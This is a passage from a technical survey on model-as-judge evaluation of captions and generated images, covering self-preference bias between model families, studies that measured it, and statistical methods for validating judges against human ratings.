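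Judges can still be lenient when they use a checklist. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) tests models that translate the text in pictures, using a checklist of questions written for each image. Two judges gave all four models slightly higher average scores than people did, but ranked them in the same order. *Judge Anything* (2025) compares checklists with overall judgments and detailed scoring guides, and none of the three works best for every judge and task.

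## Self-preference: whether a judge favours its own family's output

A judge that is lenient mainly towards generators from its own family can change their ranking, whereas equal leniency towards every generator leaves it largely intact. For example, if Gemini compares Google's image generator with OpenAI's and the two are nearly level, slightly favouring Google's images can decide the result.

Self-preference is how much higher a judge scores its own or its family's outputs than their quality and its general leniency would explain. A high score for the judge's own output isn't enough to show self-preference, because the output may be good or the judge may score everything highly.

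### Telling a bonus from leniency

Suppose two companies, A and B, each have a judge and a generator, and both judges score both generators. The table gives two invented sets of results.

| Set of results | Judge | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency only | A | 9 | 8 |
| Leniency only | B | 7 | 6 |
| Own-output bonus | A | 8 | 7 |
| Own-output bonus | B | 7 | 8 |

If judge A differs from judge B only in being more lenient, it scores both its own generator and the rival two points higher than judge B does. Taken alone, the gap for its own generator could look like favouritism, but both judges put generator A one point ahead, so there is no sign of self-preference.

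With an own-output bonus, each judge scores its own generator one point higher than the other. Neither leniency nor quality can explain this, because leniency would raise both of a judge's scores and a better generator should be ahead with both judges. Each judge's gap is its score for judge A's generator minus its score for judge B's. Subtracting judge B's gap from judge A's gives the combined size of the two bonuses, (8 − 7) − (7 − 8) = 2. In the lenient-judge case, the same calculation gives (9 − 8) − (7 − 6) = 0.

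These scores don't show how the two-point bonus is split between the judges. If people rate the generators as equal, each judge gives its own family a one-point bonus. If people rate generator A one point higher, judge A agrees with them and the whole two-point bonus comes from judge B.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, extends this calculation to any number of models:

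yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ[i = j] + eᵢⱼ.

Here yᵢⱼ is judge j's score for generator i, μ is the overall level, aᵢ is how well the generator does with every judge, bⱼ is the judge's leniency and eᵢⱼ is the remainder. The bonus γ applies only when a model judges itself. If every judge scores every generator, γ is the average of the own-output scores minus the average of all the others, or 8 − 7 = 1 point per judge in the second example. The formula assumes that leniency adds the same amount to every score, which is wrong for a judge that squeezes its scores into a narrow range.

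### Recognition and familiarity

Two 2024 studies proposed the main explanations for self-preference in judging text. Żatuchin reports in a review that Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested three models and linked self-preference to the models' ability to recognise their own summaries. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri found that judges gave higher scores to text with low perplexity, regardless of its source.

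Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds a text. For n tokens, it is

exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)).

Perplexity is lower when a model assigns higher probability to a text's tokens. It is 2 if every token has a probability of 0.5, and 10 if every token has a probability of 0.1. Models mostly write tokens to which they assign high probability, so a model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. A judge that favours low-perplexity text could therefore favour its own writing without recognising it, and a close relative's writing for the same reason.

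Later evidence fits the familiarity explanation somewhat better. Davidson and colleagues (2024) and Bai and colleagues (2025) found that models didn't consistently recognise their own output. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that rewriting both answers in one style cut self-preference by a third to a half. But Chae and colleagues (2026) found that labelling an answer as the judge's own changed the score the judge gave it, which style can't explain.

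Some apparent self-preference is also justified. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that, on questions with checkable solutions, when strong judges preferred their own answers, they did so mostly because those answers were correct.

### Twelve models score one another's captions

The most detailed study of VLMs concerns captions rather than generated images. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had twelve VLMs caption images and then score all the captions. They call their method Philautia-Eval, after a Greek word for self-love. It works as follows:

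1. Each model writes a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 images, which makes 54,000 captions.
2. Each model scores every caption from 0 to 100, once with human-written captions for reference and once without. This makes 54,000 × 12 × 2 = 1,296,000 scores.
3. For each setting, the researchers average the scores for every pair of judge and generator, which gives a table of 12 by 12.
4. They standardise each judge's twelve averages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.
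5. They then standardise each generator's twelve results in the same way, across the judges.

Standardising by judge removes the large differences in leniency between judges. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, DeepSeek-VL2 gave an average of 0.82 and Molmo 0.49. Standardising by generator removes differences in how highly the twelve judges together rated each generator's captions. A positive result for a model's own captions means the model rated them higher, relative to its other scores, than the judges did on average.

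All twelve own-caption results were above zero in both settings. The table shows the results from the setting without reference captions, along with the scores an ensemble of five of the models gave the same captions.

| Model | Its result for its own captions | Ensemble's result for those captions |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.03 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.84 | 0.18 |
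| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.83 | −0.90 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 1.26 | 0.11 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.26 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.12 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.10 | −0.33 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 1.09 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.23 |
| Eagle2-9B | 1.05 | 0.01 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.86 | −0.26 |

If models treated their own captions like any others, each result would be about as likely to be negative as positive. The chance of all twelve being positive would then be roughly 1 in 4,000, assuming the models are independent, so the pattern is very probably real.

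#### What standardising hides

The results don't measure the size of the bonus in points. Suppose eleven judges give a generator's captions exactly the same score and the generator's own model scores them higher. Its result is √11, or about 3.32, the highest possible with twelve judges, whether the difference is small or large. InternVL's 3.03 therefore means that its rating of its own captions was very unusual, but the bonus could still be small.

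Results also depend on which other judges take part. With reference captions, Qwen2.5-VL had the lowest own-caption result, 0.49, partly because LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen2.5-VL's captions exceptionally low, which increased the spread. Without LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL's result was 0.93. The reference captions also affected results. Molmo's was 2.62 with them and 0.86 without, while GPT-4o's was 0.55 with them and 1.08 without.

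Most importantly, the measure uses the judges' collective ratings as its standard of quality, and people did not rate the 54,000 captions. If one model writes captions that mention colours and also rates such captions highly, its own-caption result will be positive even if people prefer them too. And if all twelve judges overrate the same kind of caption, standardising removes any sign of that shared bias.

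Some examples do look like real errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave full marks to its own caption about beehives and a beekeeper, although the image showed wood and no beekeeper. Most of the other judges scored that caption below their average. The cause may be a repeated visual mistake rather than a preference for familiar wording, since a model that mistakes wood for beehives when writing a caption could easily do so again when checking it.

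#### Families and the ensemble remedy

Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision come from different developers but all use language models from the Qwen family. When these four judged one another's captions, nine of the twelve results were positive, the second-highest count for any group of four among the twelve models. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured its successors, LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision, which inherited parts of its training. A judge can therefore share a language model or training with the model it judges even if their names differ. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 favoured each other too, and their developers haven't published enough to explain why.

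Koyama and colleagues propose combining several judges, with weights learned from human ratings of other captions. Their ensemble of GPT-4o, InternVL, Eagle2, LLaVA-OneVision and DeepSeek-VL2 scored 0.15 overall for self-preference, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o alone. Its rank correlation with human ratings was about the same as GPT-4o's on one test set (0.564 against 0.561) and slightly lower on another (0.590 against 0.615). A smaller ensemble of GPT-4o, InternVL and Eagle2 scored 0.45 for self-preference but correlated better with human ratings than GPT-4o alone did on both sets, so it may be the better choice.

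An ensemble has an advantage on this measure because it is based on distance from the average judge, and an average of five judges will usually be close to the average of twelve. Averaging does dilute the bonus each model gives its own output, but it can't remove a preference that all the judges share.

### Gemini and GPT-5 score each other's lessons

*EduIllustrate* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing illustrated explanations of school problems, with diagrams drawn by code. Gemini 3 Pro was the main judge. As a check for self-preference, GPT-5 also scored the explanations for 20 problems.

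| Model that wrote the lessons | GPT-5's score | Gemini's score | GPT-5 minus Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.8 | 61.2 | +20.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.6 | 88.8 | −9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.8 | 63.4 | +9.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 74.6 | 67.8 | +6.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 78.8 | 81.2 | −2.4 |

Each judge scored its own lessons higher than the other judge did, by 9.2 points for Gemini and 20.6 for GPT-5. GPT-5's lessons ranked first when GPT-5 judged them and last when Gemini did. Bi and colleagues conclude that both judges favour their own lessons and that Gemini's bias is less than half as large as GPT-5's, which is one of their reasons for using Gemini.

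The scores for the three unrelated models make that comparison doubtful. On average, GPT-5 scored these models 4.6 points higher than Gemini did. If GPT-5 is simply a more lenient judge, this difference hides part of Gemini's bonus and inflates GPT-5's. Correcting for it would give bonuses of 9.2 + 4.6 = 13.8 points for Gemini and 20.6 − 4.6 = 16.0 for GPT-5, which are nearly the same.

GPT-5 seems to compress the scale rather than score everything higher, since it gave Claude's weaker lessons higher scores than Gemini did and Kimi's better ones lower scores. A straight line fitted to the three unrelated models predicts that GPT-5 would give Gemini's lessons about 81 and its own about 72. It gave them 79.6 and 81.8. By this estimate, Gemini's bonus for its own lessons almost disappears, while GPT-5's is still about 10 points.

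Both corrections are imprecise because they rest on three models and 20 problems. GPT-5's apparent bonus remains under both, but Gemini's does not. Gemini might still be underrating GPT-5's lessons, and only human ratings could rule that out.

### Text studies that found little

*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found that judges showed almost no preference for their own family's output. The benchmark tested 22 model configurations on 209 Chinese dialogues of 12 to 76 turns. For most tasks, GPT-5.2, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro judged the answers against yes-or-no criteria. After controlling for the judges' leniency and the models' ability, judges scored models from their own family only 0.4 points higher out of 100, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.24).

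As a judge, Qwen scored Qwen 3.6 Plus about 3 points higher than the other judges did when that model reasoned before answering, and 5.5 points higher when it didn't. But Qwen scored all 22 configurations about 4 points higher on average, so it was slightly less lenient than usual towards the reasoning version and slightly more lenient towards the other. The judges disagreed most about Claude Opus 4.6, by 8.7 points, although none of them belongs to its family. A gap of about nine points, like the one for Gemini's lessons in EduIllustrate, can therefore arise without self-preference.

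The criteria may also have left little room for taste. In one dialogue, the user mentions cat hair on the couch and much later asks for flowers for the home. Whether the answer recommends lilies, which are toxic to cats, is a question of fact. But written criteria don't always prevent favouritism. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier evidence that judges prefer their own family's outputs even when scoring against such criteria. Żatuchin reports that judges in the paper's own experiment favoured their families by 3.4 to 8.4 points, even though they never scored their own outputs.

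Żatuchin's own analysis uses 2025 data in which five models chose between human-written descriptions of products, research papers and films and descriptions written by each of the models. Models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than the other effects predicted. To test whether this could be chance, Żatuchin reassigned which judge counted as each generator's own in all 120 possible ways, and 17 of these gave a self-preference at least as large. The analysis would very probably have detected a self-preference of 5 points, but could easily have missed one of 2 or 3.

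The models' shared preference was far larger. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. Switching from one model to another as the judge would barely have changed that result.

Order effects can also look like self-preference, or hide it. The other judges chose Llama 3.1 70B's product descriptions over human ones 19.5 percentage points more often than Llama itself did. But the order of the two texts decided 72% of Llama's choices, compared with 26% of the other judges'. Among pairs where a judge made the same choice in both orders, Llama chose its own descriptions 1.9 points more often than the other judges chose them.

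### From captions to pictures

A VLM can assign a probability to every word of a caption it judges, because it could have written the caption itself. Most VLMs assign probabilities only to text, so a familiar picture can't have low perplexity for them in the same sense. Self-preference could still affect the scores of generated images in several ways.

A judge may favour its own family's reading of a conversation, whichever company made the image model, if a chatbot from that family wrote the image prompt. Suppose a user asks for a story illustration and adds "keep it dark", meaning the mood. The chatbot rewrites this as "a harbour at night", and the image model draws that. The judge may misread the message in the same way and give the picture full marks, while a person would call it too cheerful.

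The checklist can also introduce bias. For MDMR-Bench, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the instructions and the checklist questions, and was also the main judge. Nano Banana Pro, also from Google, was one of the generators tested and had made some of the pictures that the generators had to combine. Any advantage this gave Nano Banana Pro wasn't enough to put it first. It scored 85.1, behind OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 at 88.8. Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 judge the results, but it used the questions Gemini had written. If those questions favoured Google's generators, changing the judge would not have corrected the bias.

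A VLM related to the judge may also have selected the image. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) describes a system that generates 16 images and has a VLM pick the best. This tends to select images whose faults the VLM misses, and a judge that misses the same kinds of faults will miss them again. In the experiment, the VLM judge passed many images that people had labelled wrong. Idefics3-8B, a judge from another family, made the same kind of mistake, as did a model four times as large from the original judge's family. Using an unrelated judge therefore did not protect against errors that VLMs share.

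Some models both interpret and generate images. *SRUM* (2025) uses such a model's scores for its own pictures as a training reward. If the model can't detect that a cat's paw is the wrong colour, training will not discourage the mistake. A model that generates pictures as tokens could also assign its own pictures a higher probability, in which case familiarity could again explain a preference for them. The judges in the Image Reconstruction Game also include models that played it.

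### The few tests on generated images

No published study seems to have focused mainly on self-preference for generated images. The closest evidence comes from benchmarks that used a second judge as a check.

*VIF-Bench* (2026) tests whether generators can combine several pictures while following visual instructions such as arrows and layout boxes. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave scores out of 10 to the results of 1,241 tasks. The table shows the average of their published scores for each group of generators.

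| Generators | GPT-5's score | Gemini's score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-Image-1 and 1.5 | 7.52 | 7.63 |
| Google: Nano Banana and Nano Banana Pro | 7.17 | 6.93 |
| Four open models | 4.39 | 4.67 |

Each judge scored the rival company's pictures higher than the rival's own judge did. GPT-5 put OpenAI's generators 0.35 points ahead of Google's, while Gemini put them 0.70 ahead. Calculated as in the two-judge example, the own-output bonus is negative: 0.35 − 0.70 = −0.35. Both judges ranked all eight generators in the same order.

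This is decent evidence that neither of these two judges gives a large bonus to its own family's pictures. It doesn't rule out a small one, because the judges may differ in how heavily they penalise faults typical of one company's pictures. GPT-5 also helped design the tasks, and one generator from each company made some of the input pictures.

*IGenBench* (2026), which tests generated infographics, compares three judges on 30 items and ten generators. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Google's two Nano Banana models lower scores than GLM-4.5V or GPT-5 Mini did, and *IGenBench* presents this as a sign that Gemini doesn't favour Google. But Gemini was also stricter with other companies' generators. It gave GPT-Image-1.5 a score of 0.47, against 0.57 from GLM-4.5V and 0.52 from GPT-5 Mini. A strict judge can still favour its own family's models, so Gemini's low scores for Google don't rule out self-preference.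 The three judges ranked the generators almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.95, so any self-preference had little effect on the rankings.

None of these tests used conversations, and none varied who wrote the image prompt or the checklist.

### Testing for self-preference in a conversation

A researcher could isolate the effect of the prompt by using the same image model to draw every picture. A GPT model and a Gemini model would each turn the same conversations into image prompts, and a judge from each family would score every picture against the original conversation. The scores below are invented.

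| Judge | Pictures from GPT's prompts | Pictures from Gemini's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Gemini | 3.9 | 4.1 |

The combined bonus is (4.2 − 4.0) − (3.9 − 4.1) = 0.4 points. It can't come from a preference for one company's drawing style, because the same image model drew all the images. Human ratings on some of the conversations would show which judge the bonus comes from.

The same design works for checklists. Each family's model writes a checklist for the same pictures, and each judge answers both lists. If Google's pictures do better on Gemini's list whichever judge answers it, the questions are probably the source of the advantage. People would still need to check whether its questions cover the right things.

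Adding unrelated generators, both good and bad, helps separate a self-preference bonus from leniency and scale compression. Adding models also helps more than adding items. In Żatuchin's calculations for text, a study with five models and 200 choices for each pair of judge and generator had a 66% chance of detecting a bonus of 5 percentage points. Using fifteen times as many choices raised that chance to 85%, while adding three models raised it to 86%.

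## Human validation: why it is needed and how it is done

Human validation means checking a judge's ratings against people's ratings on a sample of the task the researcher wants to use it for. If two judges each favour images from their own model family, comparing the judges reveals that they disagree, but human ratings are needed to determine which one is wrong and by how much. Most other weaknesses of judges raise the same problem.

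### The argument

The case for human validation has four premises:

1. A picture fits a conversation if people who know the conversation would accept it.
2. Judges make patterned errors, such as favouring typical-looking pictures or scoring nearly everything highly.
3. Averaging more judge scores removes random errors but not errors that the scores share.
4. The patterns vary from task to task.

If all four are true, people have to check a sample from the same task before a researcher can know how far to trust a judge. More judge scores, or human ratings from a different task, can't replace this check.

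Even when a detail is easy to check, such as the number of white paws on a cat, a person still has to decide whether it matters in this picture and whether a later message cancelled it. An exact measurement can also be of the wrong thing. *VIF-Bench* found a correlation of only 0.36 between people's ratings of 168 pictures and a program's measurements of how closely each object matched its layout box.

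The third premise is simple arithmetic. Suppose each judge's error on a picture has two independent parts, one that all judges share and one of its own, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The error in an average of n judges then has a standard deviation of

√(0.5² + 0.5²/n).

That is 0.71 for one judge, 0.56 for four and 0.50 for a hundred. No number of judges gets it below 0.5.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models could stand in for human raters on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Every model tested on restaurant reviews passed, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, even though people agreed with one another more closely on that dataset.

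### Objections

People also disagree with each other about fit, so a low correlation with their ratings does not necessarily mean the judge is poor. Researchers can measure this disagreement and account for it, but sometimes people barely agree at all. On two sets of preferences between generated images, Omar and colleagues found human agreement of only 0.12 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works with any number of raters. One set for generated speech had an agreement of 0.01. A judge would still produce scores for such items, which would hide the lack of agreement among people. It would be better to ask people a narrower question or to report that they disagree.

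A stronger objection is that some judges already agree with people as closely as people agree with one another. The table shows correlations for the 168 pictures in VIF-Bench.

| What the rating covers | GPT-5 and people | Gemini 2.5 Flash and people | Qwen3-VL-32B and people | People and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the text | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Matching the supplied pictures | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
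| Following visual instructions | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| No leftover arrows or boxes | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Coherent scene | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Visual quality | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Average of all six | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

On visual instructions, GPT-5 did about as well as a person (0.76 against 0.75). Gemini reached only 0.53 on the same pictures, even though its correlation for the average score, in the bottom row, was nearly as high as GPT-5's. Someone who saw only that row might have picked either model to judge visual instructions. The result is a good reason to use GPT-5 for that task, but it came from human validation and can't replace it.

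*Whose Values Are Generated?* provides the best evidence against the last objection to human validation, that several VLM judges could check one another much more cheaply. The table shows how well the study's three people and three VLMs agreed on the 60 comparisons of generated images described earlier. A VLM's answer counted only if it was the same in both image orders.

| Comparison | Same answer | Kappa |
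|---|---|---|
| One person and another | 54% | 0.30 |
| One judge and another | 74% | 0.55 |
| Best judge and the majority of people | 50% | 0.30 |
| Majority of judges and majority of people | 38% | 0.15 |

The study clearly shows that judges can agree because they make the same mistake, although its sample of sixty pairs is small and the exact kappas are uncertain. The three judges agreed with one another much more than their majority vote agreed with people, mainly because they all tended not to call two images equal. Without human ratings, a researcher would have seen only the decent agreement among the judges and probably trusted the majority. The majority vote also did worse than the best judge alone, and nobody could have identified that judge without the human answers.

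### The Image Reconstruction Game

*The Image Reconstruction Game* (Hakimov, D'Agostini and colleagues, June 2026) tested judges on pictures produced through a conversation between two models. A VLM, the describer, sees a target picture and tells an image generator how to reproduce it. The generator never sees the target. After each attempt, the describer compares the result with the target and sends a correction, for up to ten turns.

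Each pairing of describer and generator played 140 games, called episodes, with ten easy and ten hard targets for each of seven kinds of picture, including bar graphs, geometry diagrams and photographs. Three of the paper's authors and three VLMs rated all 140 episodes for one pairing, GPT-5.2 with GPT-Image-1.5. They scored each result's similarity to the target from 0 to 10 and judged whether the first or the last attempt was closer to it.

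| Rater | Correlation with people's scores | Average score for the last attempt | Same choice of attempt as people | Kappa for that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.56 | 7.1 | 60.9% | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.51 | 6.7 | 54.9% | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.41 | 7.5 | 48.9% | −0.01 |
| A person | 0.48 | 6.0 | 65.2% | 0.29 |

The correlations between pairs of people ranged from 0.42 to 0.56, with a mean of 0.48. GPT-5.2, at 0.56, seems to have agreed with people better than they agreed with one another, though the comparison may be unfair because an average of several people's scores is less noisy than one person's and so easier to match.

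#### What a perfect judge would get

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters from the correlation r between two of them:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

If the human score is the average of all three raters' scores, its reliability is 3 × 0.48 / (1 + 2 × 0.48) = 0.73, and the remaining 27% of its variation is noise. A perfect judge, whose scores matched the average of an unlimited number of such raters, would therefore have a correlation of only √0.73, about 0.86, with the human score. GPT-5.2's correlation of 0.56 should be compared with 0.86 rather than 1.

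One can also calculate how well a fourth person would do. The expected correlation between one new rater and the average of k others is

r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × r),

which comes to 0.59 here. GPT-5.2 was therefore slightly worse than an extra person would have been, rather than better. The same caution applies to the 0.76 in VIF-Bench. If that figure compares GPT-5 with an average of several people, one more person would have scored higher than 0.75.

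Being nearly as good as one extra person is not enough for GPT-5.2 to replace human raters, because a single person's score is a poor guide to what people in general think. One person's score has an expected correlation of √0.48, or 0.69, with the general view, and GPT-5.2's would be about 0.56 / 0.86 = 0.65. Averaging ten people's scores would raise the correlation to about 0.95, whereas asking GPT-5.2 ten times would remove only the random part of its error.

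#### Generous, but not evenly

On average, all three judges scored pictures 0.7 to 1.5 points higher than people did. Subtracting the difference would correct a judge's average but not its scores for particular kinds of picture.

| Kind of picture | People | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-VL-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar graphs, hard | 5.2 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| Function plots, hard | 5.3 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
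| Photographs, hard | 6.8 | 7.6 | 7.1 | 7.7 |

People rated the hard bar graphs and function plots about equally, while GPT-5.2 scored the bar graphs 2.6 points higher. Subtracting 1.1 points from all its scores would still leave the bar graphs about a point too high and would put the function plots 1.6 points too low. Each row covers only ten episodes, so the individual figures are rough. Still, all three judges overrated the bar graphs by a lot, and averaging their scores would not remove this shared error.

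GPT-5.2 had also written the descriptions for these pictures, so self-preference might explain some of its generosity. It can't explain Qwen's, which was greater.

The study has clear limits as evidence about fit. Its raters knew what the project was testing, which could have affected their ratings. They also rated only one pairing of models, and they judged similarity to a target rather than fit with a conversation. Although a target makes the standard more definite, the correlation between raters' scores was only 0.48. People might agree even less when judging fit with a long conversation, where several different pictures could be right.

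### Why other studies report correlations above 0.8

The human checks for YANAMI and IMUG-Bench, described earlier, gave correlations of 0.8 or more, except for the average for pictures in IMUG-Bench, which was 0.75. Those judges may be better, but correlations also depend on the pictures and the questions.

Pooling pictures from strong and weak generators can raise the correlation between human and judge scores. Suppose that the quality of one generator's pictures has a variance of 1, and that the human and the judge each add an independent error with a variance of 1. The correlation between their scores for that generator's pictures is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. If the sample includes other generators, and the generators' averages have a variance of 2, the correlation rises to (1 + 2) / (1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75, although the judge is no better at telling apart two pictures by the same generator. A variance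 of 2 is realistic, since the average scores of the eight generators in VIF-Bench ranged from 3.9 to 7.6 and had about that variance.

IMUG-Bench calculated each correlation within one generator and one class of task, so pooling doesn't explain its result. But its judge scored specific points, and narrower questions tend to give better agreement. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, the kappa of 0.15 was for judging which of two images showed a value more strongly. For judging only whether an image showed the value at all, the best method had a kappa of 0.65 with people.

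Averaging ratings across criteria also raises agreement. GPT-5's correlations with people on the six VIF-Bench criteria averaged 0.67, but the correlation for the average score was 0.78, because errors on different criteria partly cancel. The correlations between people rose similarly, from an average of 0.67 to 0.80. A study that reports only the average score can therefore make a judge look much better than it is on a single criterion, such as recognising a coherent scene.

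A researcher who wants to rank very different generators by their average scores is right to check the judge on exactly that task. But the resulting 0.8 doesn't show that the judge can pick the better of two pictures from one good generator.

### How to run a human check

A sound check of a judge of fit might go like this:

1. Draw a random sample of conversations, with pictures from every generator in the comparison.
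2. Separately, collect hard cases, such as pictures that miss a detail from an early turn, pictures on which judges disagree, and plainly bad pictures.
3. Have at least three people rate each picture without knowing the generator, the judge's score or one another's ratings.
4. Have them read the whole conversation and note what the picture needs to show before they see any checklist.
5. Report how well people agree with one another, how well the judge agrees with people, and both sides' average scores, overall and for each generator.
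6. Repeat the comparison whenever the judge changes, including its prompt or scale.

The random sample and the hard cases need to stay separate. Hard cases are the quickest way to find out what a judge misses, but the judge will make more mistakes on them than in normal use, so mixing them into the random sample would make the estimated error rates too high.

The fourth step guards against the influence of models' suggestions on the raters. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, the raters didn't know the automatic verdicts, but they saw evidence proposed by models, which they could accept, reject or add to. Some proposals came from models that had seen the image, and others from models that had read only a description of the scene. The image-based method had a kappa of 0.65 with the human verdicts when the raters worked from its own proposals, but 0.45 when the same people worked from the other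 proposals. For the description-based method, kappa fell from 0.58 to 0.29. People who start from a model's list probably overlook some of the evidence that the model left out.

The same study shows why the report should include kappa. On one value, the description-based method agreed with people in 106 of 120 verdicts, or 88.3%. In 104 of those, both answered that the image didn't show the value. People found the value 16 times and the method found only 2 of these, so kappa was 0.20. Agreement could be just as high for a rare mistake, such as a forgotten paw, even if the judge missed most cases of it.

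Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that practical guides already recommend running a new judge on the same human-labelled items. This takes little work because the old human ratings are still valid. Adding a new generator takes more work because people need to rate some of its pictures too.

### The alternative annotator test

Suppose the check gives a correlation of 0.6. No general rule determines whether that is good enough to replace human raters. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed asking instead whether the judge represents the group of raters as well as one of its members does. Their test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items. It has five steps:

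1. Leave out one person.
2. On each item, compare how well the judge and the missing person match the remaining people.
3. Count how often the judge does at least as well, and how often the person does. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, which reflects the judge's lower cost.
5. Repeat for each person, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

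Suppose Ana says a picture fits, Ben and Carla say it doesn't, and the judge agrees with Ben and Carla. If we leave Ana out, the judge matches both remaining people and Ana matches neither, so the judge wins that item. If we leave out Ben or Carla instead, the judge and the person left out each match one of the two remaining people, which is a tie. With three raters, the judge has to win against two of them over the whole sample.

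Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.1 when the judge replaces crowdworkers and 0.2 when it replaces experts, whose time costs more. The original results cover 2024 models, so they are mainly of historical interest.

The original test works best when the same few people rate every item, which is often impractical. The new version by Omar and colleagues needs only three or more ratings per item, from anyone. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items, takes three human ratings for each and calculates their agreement. It then replaces one of the three with the judge's rating and calculates the agreement again. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the samples,

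agreement with the judge + 0.1 × (1 − human agreement) > human agreement.

If human agreement is 0.40, the allowance is 0.06, so agreement with the judge may fall to just above 0.34. The allowance is only 0.013 when human agreement is 0.87, as it was on Flickr8k-Expert, in which people rate how well captions match photographs. Every judge failed there, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, which lowered agreement only from 0.87 to 0.85.

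With a standard prompt that asked for reasoning first, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Choosing the best prompt for each raised this to 95. Models that would pass with 300 items often passed with about 100. On a set of small photographs with known correct labels, 9 combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and 8 of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This suggests that the test separates good raters from bad ones.

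When people barely agree, a judge that answers at random can pass the test, because the allowance is large and there is little agreement to lose. In simulations, this started to happen when human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is 0.2 or above, which would rule out most of their own datasets of preferences between generated outputs.

Passing also means only that the judge resembles the people in the sample, including in anything they overlooked.

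### Correcting an average

A judge that isn't good enough to replace people can still help to estimate how many of a generator's pictures fit. Suppose a judge passes 70% of 1,000 pictures. A human check shows that it passes 90% of the pictures that people accept, which is its sensitivity, and rejects 60% of those that people reject, which is its specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an old correction from medical testing:

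true share = (judge's share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here the formula gives (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.50, or 60%. The counts for 100 typical pictures show why.

| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| People reject | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The judge wrongly passes 16 pictures and wrongly rejects 6, so its total is 10 too high. The correction fixes the total but can't identify which 16 of the 70 passes are wrong. (For a single picture, a researcher would need something like the prediction intervals described earlier.)

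The corrected figure is also less certain than it looks. Its variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²,

where p is the judge's share, θ is the corrected share, q₁ is the sensitivity and q₀ is the specificity. The judge scored n pictures, while people accepted m₁ of the pictures they checked and rejected m₀. If people checked 200 pictures, accepting 120 and rejecting 80, the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 72%. It still includes the uncorrected 70%.

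The main reason is the formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Here it is 0.5, so dividing by it doubles any error in the numerator. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 human labels are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. But the corrected share in that example is 0%, and the interval can't go below zero, so most researchers would probably need more labels.

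#### Prediction-powered inference

If the 200 pictures are a random sample, people's ratings already provide an unbiased estimate of their own. Prediction-powered inference starts from that estimate and uses the judge to make it more precise, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains. Fiedler gives the formula for a version called PPI++:

estimate = people's share in the sample + λ × (judge's share in the other pictures − judge's share in the sample).

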